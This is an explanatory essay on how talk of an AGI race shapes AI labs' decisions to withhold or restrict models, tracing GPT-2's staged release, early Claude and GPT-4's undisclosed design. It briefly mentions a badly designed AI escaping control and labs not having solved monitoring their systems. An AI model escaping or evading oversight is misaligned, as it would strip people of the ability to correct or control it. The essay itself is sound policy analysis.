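# How the race to superintelligence shapes AI laboratories' decisions to restrict access to their models

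## What race framing is, and the ways a laboratory can restrict a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. A handful of companies, most of them American, say they are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Along the way they produce models, which generate text, code or images on request. Models are large files of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a company arrives at by training on huge amounts of data. Since 2019 these companies have increasingly kept their strongest models to themselves or given them only to chosen users, usually citing the harm the models could do. Over the same years many of their leaders have talked of a race. People disagree about how much the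 race has influenced the restrictions.

### AGI, superintelligence and the race

Definitions of AGI differ enough that a company can claim to have reached AGI under one and still be well short of it under another. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* describes it more plainly as an AI that could replace more or less anyone with a desk job.

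Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The word has recently gained a second meaning in Washington. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence at a summit in Shenzhen that November, but he almost certainly meant AI in general.

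Race framing describes AI development as a contest in which whoever reaches AGI or superintelligence first gains a decisive or lasting advantage. This goes beyond ordinary competition, in which the second-best car maker can still sell cars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as telling reporters in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

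The argument for this rests on AI's effect on AI research. A system that can do an AI engineer's work helps to build its successor, which does the same work better, so progress accelerates. If that happens, a lead of a few months may widen, whereas in most industries it would shrink. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as defining this as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Some analysts suggest that a superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a shield that stops every missile, and that nuclear deterrence would then fail. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence.

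Transformer traces how three ideas spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever builds it first will keep a lasting advantage. The argument for racing depends on all three. If AGI arrives gradually, rivals have time to catch up. If rivals can gain its benefits through copying and espionage, being first is worth about as much as it is in any other business.

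Race framing also has a safety version. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, makes much the same case for an American lead over China in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed that the leader would want to use its lead for safety and that China would not attack while the lead grew. A company can apply Aschenbrenner's argument to its own rivals, but part of the reply applies there too, because a leading company would also have to choose to slow down.

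### Whether "race" describes the world

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of talking as if there were one, and later critics have kept this distinction. The dangers they described included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in large part remains one: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke pointed out that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, that most of their influential advisers doubt it is imminent, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that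 the country's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and is about spreading AI through industry. The government has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised only around $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" at a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports a speech in which Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but a country that is behind has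 good reason to say that. Public plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. Rendall and colleagues, who share Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts, say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

Much of the critical work also comes from one group of collaborators. Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue the point separately in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), saying that the rhetoric has moved towards a race but that they do not think one is under way. Lawfare contributors object instead that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that AI knowledge leaks too easily for anyone to hold a lead by withholding it.

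The objection to the US–China version looks strong, at least for a race to AGI as opposed to ordinary rivalry over technology. But it doesn't rule out a race between companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that a race to AGI exists, mainly among American firms. Those firms are the nearest rivals for a laboratory deciding whether to release a model, and China matters most when the government gets involved. A mistaken belief in a race can also influence the people who hold it, though people who warn of a race may not believe in one. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was warning American intelligence officials as early as 2017 of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and saying that his company would need billions from the government to match it. One official came to think it was a sales pitch.

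### The degrees of access

A developer can give people access to its model in several ways, which range from closed to open.

The most closed option is internal deployment, in which only the company's own staff and systems use the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that outsiders may not know such a model exists, or may know it only from samples the developer picked. DeepMind kept its language model Gopher internal, though the public knew it existed.

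A slightly less restrictive option is to give access only to selected partners, such as a few firms or research groups. The developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off a partner's access. Solaiman notes that outsiders can still get access when people share passwords or screens, and that if partners hold the weights themselves, the developer can hardly tell who else has them.

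A laboratory can also tier access, giving everyone some version of the model and giving more to people who verify who they are and what they need it for. Google's cloud service for image analysis was an early, similar case. Its face recognition worked only on a set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use it. This approach restricts one ability and leaves the rest of the product open, which suits dual-use capabilities, meaning those that serve defence or research as well as attack. The usual example is skill at finding flaws in software.

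General access through an interface means anyone can sign up to use the model on a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer still sees the requests, sets limits, and can ban a user or withdraw a feature.

With open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by removing its safety controls, and the developer cannot take it back. Solaiman has a further level for fully open systems, whose makers also publish the training data and everything else. One example is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together.

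The largest step on this scale is from an interface to open weights, because a laboratory can reverse every earlier step but not this one. A staged release moves a model along the scale with checks between steps, but it can fail at the step to open weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. A laboratory can also offer one model at several degrees of access at once, so saying that it "released" the model doesn't make clear who can use which version. Staff may use the model without safeguards, while partners get most of it and the public gets a version that refuses certain requests.

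### Withholding the model and withholding the method

A company can decide separately whether to release a model and whether to disclose how it made it. Solaiman sorts what a developer might release into the model itself, the material outsiders need to judge its risks (evaluation results, information about the training data), and the material they need to reproduce it. The last group includes the training code, a technical paper on the training process, the settings and the measurements taken during training. She writes that developers may withhold the material needed for reproduction because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse, and the material on risk because of concerns about intellectual property, consent and privacy.

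*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool. An interface lets people use the tool without giving them the file, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building a copy.

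Shevlane argues against relying on selective publication because people given "how to" information either know too little to use the technology or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. Users could either get no text or find a substitute for the missing code online and have the complete chatbot. A developer also cannot recall information, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

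Keeping the method secret costs a company little in sales and protects its lead, so a competitive firm has reason to do it whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence. Withholding the model from customers loses revenue and needs further explanation. But customers' access to a model can also reveal something about how it was made. Outsiders used OpenAI's interface to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models it offered there, which the company had not stated. A rival can go further and train its own model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation, so even a company happy to sell to everyone may want to know who its customers are.

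### Four routes from the race to restriction

The race can make models more dangerous. Companies that aim at AGI want each system to be more capable than the last, and harmful abilities tend to come with useful ones. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, such as limited access. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring its systems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A developer with no rivals would have the same reason to restrict a dangerous model, but the race speeds up development, so the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready.

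Disclosure helps rivals. A published method saves a competitor months of trial and error, and an open interface lets it distil the model. This is the most ordinary of the routes, common to any industry with trade secrets, but helping a rival matters more to a laboratory that believes the race has a finish line. It matters even more if models speed up the development of their own successors, because the best use of a strong model may then be internal. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which they consider a drawback because it makes public debate about the risks harder.

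Another worry is that releasing a model pushes competitors to hurry. A new model shows them what is possible and leads their investors and customers to expect something similar. They respond by testing less and launching sooner. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of this dynamic in 2016, and it is usually called acceleration risk. It can justify withholding a model that is harmless in itself. A laboratory that takes this risk seriously also has a reason not to boast about a model it is withholding.

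Finally, governments may come to see a model as a strategic asset. Under President Biden, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly, by several accounts, to stay ahead on AGI. Officials who see chips as strategic may see the models that run on them the same way, and may ask a company to keep its models from foreigners or to let the government examine them first. The race framing can also lead officials to favor wider access. Transformer reports that David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, held that winning means the world runs on American technology. Someone who believes that wants American models used everywhere.

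### The pressure to release, and explanations without a race

Sacks's view has a commercial counterpart. A model that nobody outside the laboratory can use brings in no revenue or users, and a rival's launch takes revenue and users away. Mint reports that laboratories have ideas for restraining wayward models but fear that using these ideas would put them at a disadvantage. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case, in which the first AGI wins everything and it is therefore worth launching an unfinished and unsafe one to beat the other side. According to The Wire China, strong, free open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have already changed American companies' decisions about open release, including OpenAI's.

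A race can push a company either to release a model or to restrict it, so saying that a company restricted a model "because of the race" explains little. An explanation has to say how the race led to the restriction and why the pressure to release the model was outweighed.

Some restrictions may have nothing to do with a race. Large models need a great deal of computing power for every request, and a company without enough of it has to turn customers away, whatever it thinks of superintelligence. A company might also restrict a model for publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who is critical of the industry, has accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He was talking about regulation, but the same suspicion could easily apply to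 companies' warnings about their own products. Fear of liability could also lead a company to restrict a model, even without a safety team's concerns. Solaiman observes that nobody has settled who is responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and that wider deployment makes harm more likely.

### What would tell these apart

Each explanation leads one to expect somewhat different facts.

| Reason for the restriction | What one would expect to see | What would tell against it |
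|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Test results from before the decision; limits on the dangerous ability only; wider access once safeguards work | Limits that stay after rivals have sold equal models without harm |
| Disclosure helps rivals | Silence about training methods; bans on distillation or on competitors as customers | Full publication of the methods while the model stays closed |
| Release hurries everyone | Restraint even where tests found little danger; few public claims about results | Announcements of record scores for a model that nobody can use |
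| The state sees a strategic asset | Orders, letters or agreements; rules that turn on nationality | Officials who learn of the restriction along with the public |
| Computing capacity is scarce | Waiting lists, quotas and high prices for everyone; relief when new data centres open | Refusal of paying customers while capacity stands idle |
| Publicity | A loud announcement, thin evidence and an early general release | A long and costly restriction, with outside testers who confirm the danger |
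| Liability | Terms that shift blame to customers; absence from countries with strict laws | The same limits where no lawsuit is likely |

The signs overlap, and some of the most visible are the least useful. A quota on requests saves computing power, and Shevlane lists quotas both as a way to control use and as a way to keep people from copying the model through its outputs. An outsider who sees only the quota cannot tell which purpose it serves.

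A rival's launch is ambiguous in much the same way. Suppose a company holds back a model, a competitor releases an equally capable one, and the company opens access a week later. The competitor's release has lowered the marginal risk of the company's own release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models already make possible. It has also made the company more likely to lose customers if it waits. The timing fits a safety motive and a commercial one equally well. It would be stronger evidence of the company's motive if the company had written down beforehand what would make it open access, and then kept to that.

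A laboratory can also have more than one motive for a restriction. Shevlane, who favours structured access, says that OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an interface partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. When a restriction also makes money, a company's safety explanation may be true, but the restriction is poor evidence for it. Decisions that disadvantage the company are better evidence of its motives, as are records from before the decision, though outsiders seldom get to read them.

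## GPT-2, 2019: OpenAI moves away from its promise of openness

GPT-2 was the first well-known language model that a leading laboratory held back because of the harm it might do. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released it in four steps over nearly nine months. The decision drew attention partly because the company had promised at its founding to share its work, though its founders had always had some private reservations about doing so.

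### The promise and the founders' doubts

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that believed in distributing AI as broadly and evenly as possible. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Altman and Musk, promised more in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman said he expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than the rest.

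The founders worried most about Google, which owned DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's openness was therefore partly a response to a race, meant to keep any one company from owning the resulting technology.

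Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that sharing designs would let whoever cared least about safety win the race. He imagined two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he is faster because he skips the testing. Alexander thought the best hope was for the most capable researchers to join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

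Alexander's argument depends on AI jumping quickly from well below human ability to far above it, which he called a hard takeoff, and on powerful AI being difficult to control. He accepted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the main danger is then that somebody monopolises AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard (2016) replied that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale. If few people have that much computing power, a careless person who downloads the plans still can't build the system.

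On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem. Earlier copies of the email redacted the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) names him. Musk forwarded the email to other OpenAI founders, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, answered within the hour. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an overwhelming amount of hardware. As AI gets closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

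OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued the company, as evidence that he had never thought its mission required open-sourcing AGI. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was competing with Google and Facebook for researchers, and many researchers want to publish. So Sutskever had a competitive reason to be open at first and a safety reason to be less open later.

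Some of the founders' reservations predated Alexander's essay. In June 2015 Altman expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founding statement mentioned neither. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more candid in a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

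Competition was another argument against openness. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that OpenAI lacked the money to compete seriously with Google. He added that by publishing its research OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". The previous summer he had sent them a news report on Beijing's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". But both discussions turned to money and corporate structure, and the emails record no decision to publish less because of Google or China.

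In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, which Jack Clark (2018), then its policy director, appended to his testimony to Congress that month. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. It also worried that a late race to AGI could leave no time for precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI gave no commercial reason in the Charter for publishing less. The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in 2018 it also deleted a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly.

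Musk sued OpenAI over this history. His lawyers complained in 2024 that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). At the trial, his lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and Musk said he would appeal.

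In an October 2022 email that came out at the trial, Altman told the board that he wanted to release an open model about as capable as GPT-3 before a rival did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to get funding. The email is weak evidence of the motives behind a decision made more than three years earlier, but it shows that a company can use an open release against its competitors.

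### How openness can leave less time for safety

Between OpenAI's founding and its Charter, Nick Bostrom worked through the case for and against openness more carefully than either side had. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017), he expected openness to be mostly good for society in the near term. Published code and science cost almost nothing to copy, so more people can use them, and researchers can build on one another's results.

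They also make AI advance faster, and it is harder to say whether that is good. People alive today may want powerful AI to arrive while they can still benefit from it. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would care much less about when it arrives and much more about whether the transition goes well.

The argument depends mainly on how far the leading developer is ahead of the others. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can stop to do the work and still finish first. If it has been publishing its code and methods and its rivals are only three months behind, stopping for six months would let them overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure takes no time but makes the system weaker. Bostrom concluded that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time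 advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that a developer could not win the race while using any safety method that slowed it down or limited its system's performance.

Openness about safety methods has a different effect. If the leader publishes a safety method that is easy to apply, its rivals can use it too, so whoever wins the race is more likely to have used it. Openness about goals lets others judge whether to support a developer or work with it. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good for both present and future people. Governments and the public also need to know what a system can do in order to prepare for it, but the same information shows rivals what is possible and where to invest.

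Critics were already applying this reasoning to OpenAI. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that by sharing its results, the company helped new competitors approach DeepMind's level, including some who might care less about safety. But Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a small group create AGI and determine its values. Bostrom's argument doesn't remove that fear, and it assumes that the leader would spend its extra time on safety. The same assumption is the weak point in Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead.

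### The four releases

GPT-2 produced text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style. Its best-known sample was a news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI described the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* and an accompanying technical paper, but it released only the smallest of the four versions and withheld the training data and training code.

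OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It quoted its Charter's forecast that it would publish less in the future and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

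| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| Early May | 355 million | Larger versions for selected research partners; sample outputs for work on detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month review and a template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
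| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model, a detector and a final report |

(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower parameter counts for the smaller versions and corrected them later.)

Four outside groups studied the larger versions before OpenAI released them to the public. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect text from versions of the model retrained on a particular subject.

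### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her collaborator Miles McCain found that readers trusted GPT-2's writing almost as much as real journalism. In the August review, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for genuine *New York Times* articles. By November, the researchers had compared versions of the model, and readers gave text from the largest an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version.

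OpenAI treated the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest model. Within its limits, this argument from marginal risk is sound, since a forger gained little by moving up from the August version. But OpenAI itself had released the August version, and measured from the version it released in May, the increase in score was over four times as large. A company that always compares its next model with the last one it released can reach high risk through small steps that each look harmless.

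The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted the tool or that a shortage of written propaganda had been holding such groups back.

OpenAI found it hard to detect GPT-2's writing reliably. Its researchers' simple classifier was about 95 percent accurate when the model chose each word from only its 40 most likely candidates. When the model could choose from its whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to between the mid-70s and the high 80s, depending on the size of the model. A better detector, which OpenAI published in November, caught about 95 percent of text from the full model, but OpenAI still advised against relying on it alone. When machine-written text is rare, even an accurate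 detector can make more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 posts that people wrote, so about five in every six accusations are false.

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found little evidence of actual misuse. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later set out the scale of release from closed to open. She and her colleagues had monitored online forums where people might plan to abuse the model. They found some discussion of using it for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. They acknowledged that they could not see every threat, and a state with a propaganda programme would probably not have discussed it on a public forum.

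### Publicity, caution or rehearsal

Many machine-learning researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its results. Critics made the same charge in 2026 when Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

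OpenAI replied that GPT-2 itself mattered less than getting researchers used to deciding what was safe to publish. Models would become more dangerous, and researchers would need that practice before a mistake could do serious harm. By this argument, withholding GPT-2 could be justified even if OpenAI had overestimated its danger. Software security already had a custom of this kind, in which people who find a flaw warn the maker before telling the public, but AI did not.

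Others rebuilt the model quickly. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made his own 1.5-billion-parameter version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he did not want to set a precedent for ignoring a laboratory's safety concerns, because a later model might be more dangerous. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the full model. They had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing and argued that anyone with similar resources could do the same.

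The Brown replica was freely available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and nobody could trace a wave of fake news or spam to it. The direct danger was therefore probably smaller than OpenAI had feared in February. The restriction also delayed public access to a model of this size by only about six months, because students with donated computing were able to build a replica from a published paper. An intelligence agency could presumably have done so sooner.

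The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity fits the February announcement fairly well. OpenAI made striking claims in the press while its evidence of harm consisted mostly of samples, and the most useful measurements came later. The company was also about to need a great deal of money. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and Altman told Musk that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. But if OpenAI had wanted only headlines, which it got on the first day, it would have had no need to spend the rest of the year recruiting outside researchers and publishing results that made its own fears look exaggerated. The published emails don't settle whether publicity was the motive, because none date from between late December 2018 and early March 2019.

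The claim about building a practice is the best supported, though only in a modest form. OpenAI set out its reasons in advance, had outsiders test the model, and widened access when they found little harm. Leahy's change of mind is the clearest sign that the practice could influence someone outside the company. The Brown release shows that people who disagreed with the practice could ignore it.

The race seems to have had little to do with this restriction. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and advertised what the model could do, but withheld the finished model. A laboratory worried mainly about rivals would have kept its method quiet and perhaps said nothing about the results. OpenAI's choice was sensible if the danger was spammers, who needed a working model. In Bostrom's terms it was poor protection against a race, because OpenAI stayed open about its science and capability, the kinds of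 openness that help competitors. By August, Nvidia had announced a language model more than five times as large. Withholding the training code and data would have slowed competitors a little, but evidently not much.

OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. It provided access through its interface but, unlike with GPT-2, never published the weights. It did not release another language model with open weights until August 2025.

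## GPT-4 and the first Claude, 2022–2023: holding back so as not to speed up the race

OpenAI held back GPT-2 mainly because spammers and propagandists might misuse it. By 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving another reason for restraint: a release might make other developers hurry. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, calls this acceleration risk. OpenAI feared that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

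### Anthropic keeps Claude for research

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company decided to use Claude for safety research first and release it publicly later. It wrote that it had since started to release Claude because the chatbot's lead over the best publicly available models was now "smaller". Anthropic announced Claude as a commercial product on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-4.

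Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its research papers. It published work on making models safer and on checking whether they are safe, but generally not work that makes AI better at all kinds of tasks, because it did not want to speed up progress. This division roughly fits Bostrom's argument about openness, in which sharing safety methods helps whoever wins the race to win it safely.

The division is hard to maintain because some safety methods also make a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers they prefer, which makes it both less offensive and more useful. In December 2022 Anthropic published a paper on a variant called Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human rating with a model's own judgements, based on written principles. Three months later OpenAI cited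 that paper when it described one of its main tools for teaching GPT-4 which requests to refuse. Anthropic's safety research therefore reached a rival quickly and probably helped its product.

Anthropic's whole position involved a similar trade-off. It believed that some safety problems appear only in the largest models, so it had to build such models to study them, but building them could speed up the race. In 2022 it chose to train models near the frontier and release them later. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front. The same reader pointed out that a "smaller" gap still counts as a gap. If Claude was still ahead of every public model in early 2023, releasing it moved the public frontier forward, though perhaps not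 by much.

Others doubted that the restraint would last. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, who would all gain from going faster. He also found no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. This omission is serious because the case for holding Claude back depends entirely on that effect.

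Money may also have influenced the release. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on the essay *Anthropic*, a commenter recalled that Claude's first limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300 million. The commenter was writing from memory, and the dates also fit Anthropic's own explanation, because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of FTX's collapse.

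In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed rival models on most of the common benchmarks. People who dealt with the company in 2022 disagree about whether it had promised to stay behind the frontier. In the essay, Anthropic said that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is much weaker than a promise.

### What OpenAI left out of its report on GPT-4

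When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it offered the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers and opened a waiting list for software developers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many test results, including a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. But it includes almost nothing about how the model was made. OpenAI withheld the architecture, including the model's size, as well as the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

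OpenAI had published GPT-2's design but held back the finished model. With GPT-4 it did the reverse, letting customers use the finished model while keeping the design secret. Hiding the design does little to stop a spammer, but it may slow down a competitor or a careless developer who wants to compete.

OpenAI did share one finding that rivals could use. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, and OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It published the general form of the curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation used in training and c is the loss that remains however much computation is used. It did not publish the values of a, b and c, and it plotted computation on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. A rival could therefore learn that a very large training run would improve a model predictably,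 but not how large OpenAI's run had been. The predictability may well have been more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for such a run. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to register predictions of its models' abilities before future large training runs, and hoped others in the field would adopt the same goal.

The day after the launch, Vincent reported in The Verge article *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, had called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more once models made it easy to cause a great deal of harm.

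When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said that the company had simply been wrong. But the new policy was less of a reversal than he made it sound, at least for him, because he had predicted in a January 2016 email that OpenAI would become less open as AI got closer.

### The forecasters OpenAI hired

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it launched GPT-4, and it gave acceleration risk as one of the reasons. It also hired forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to estimate that risk. It asked them how changes to the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

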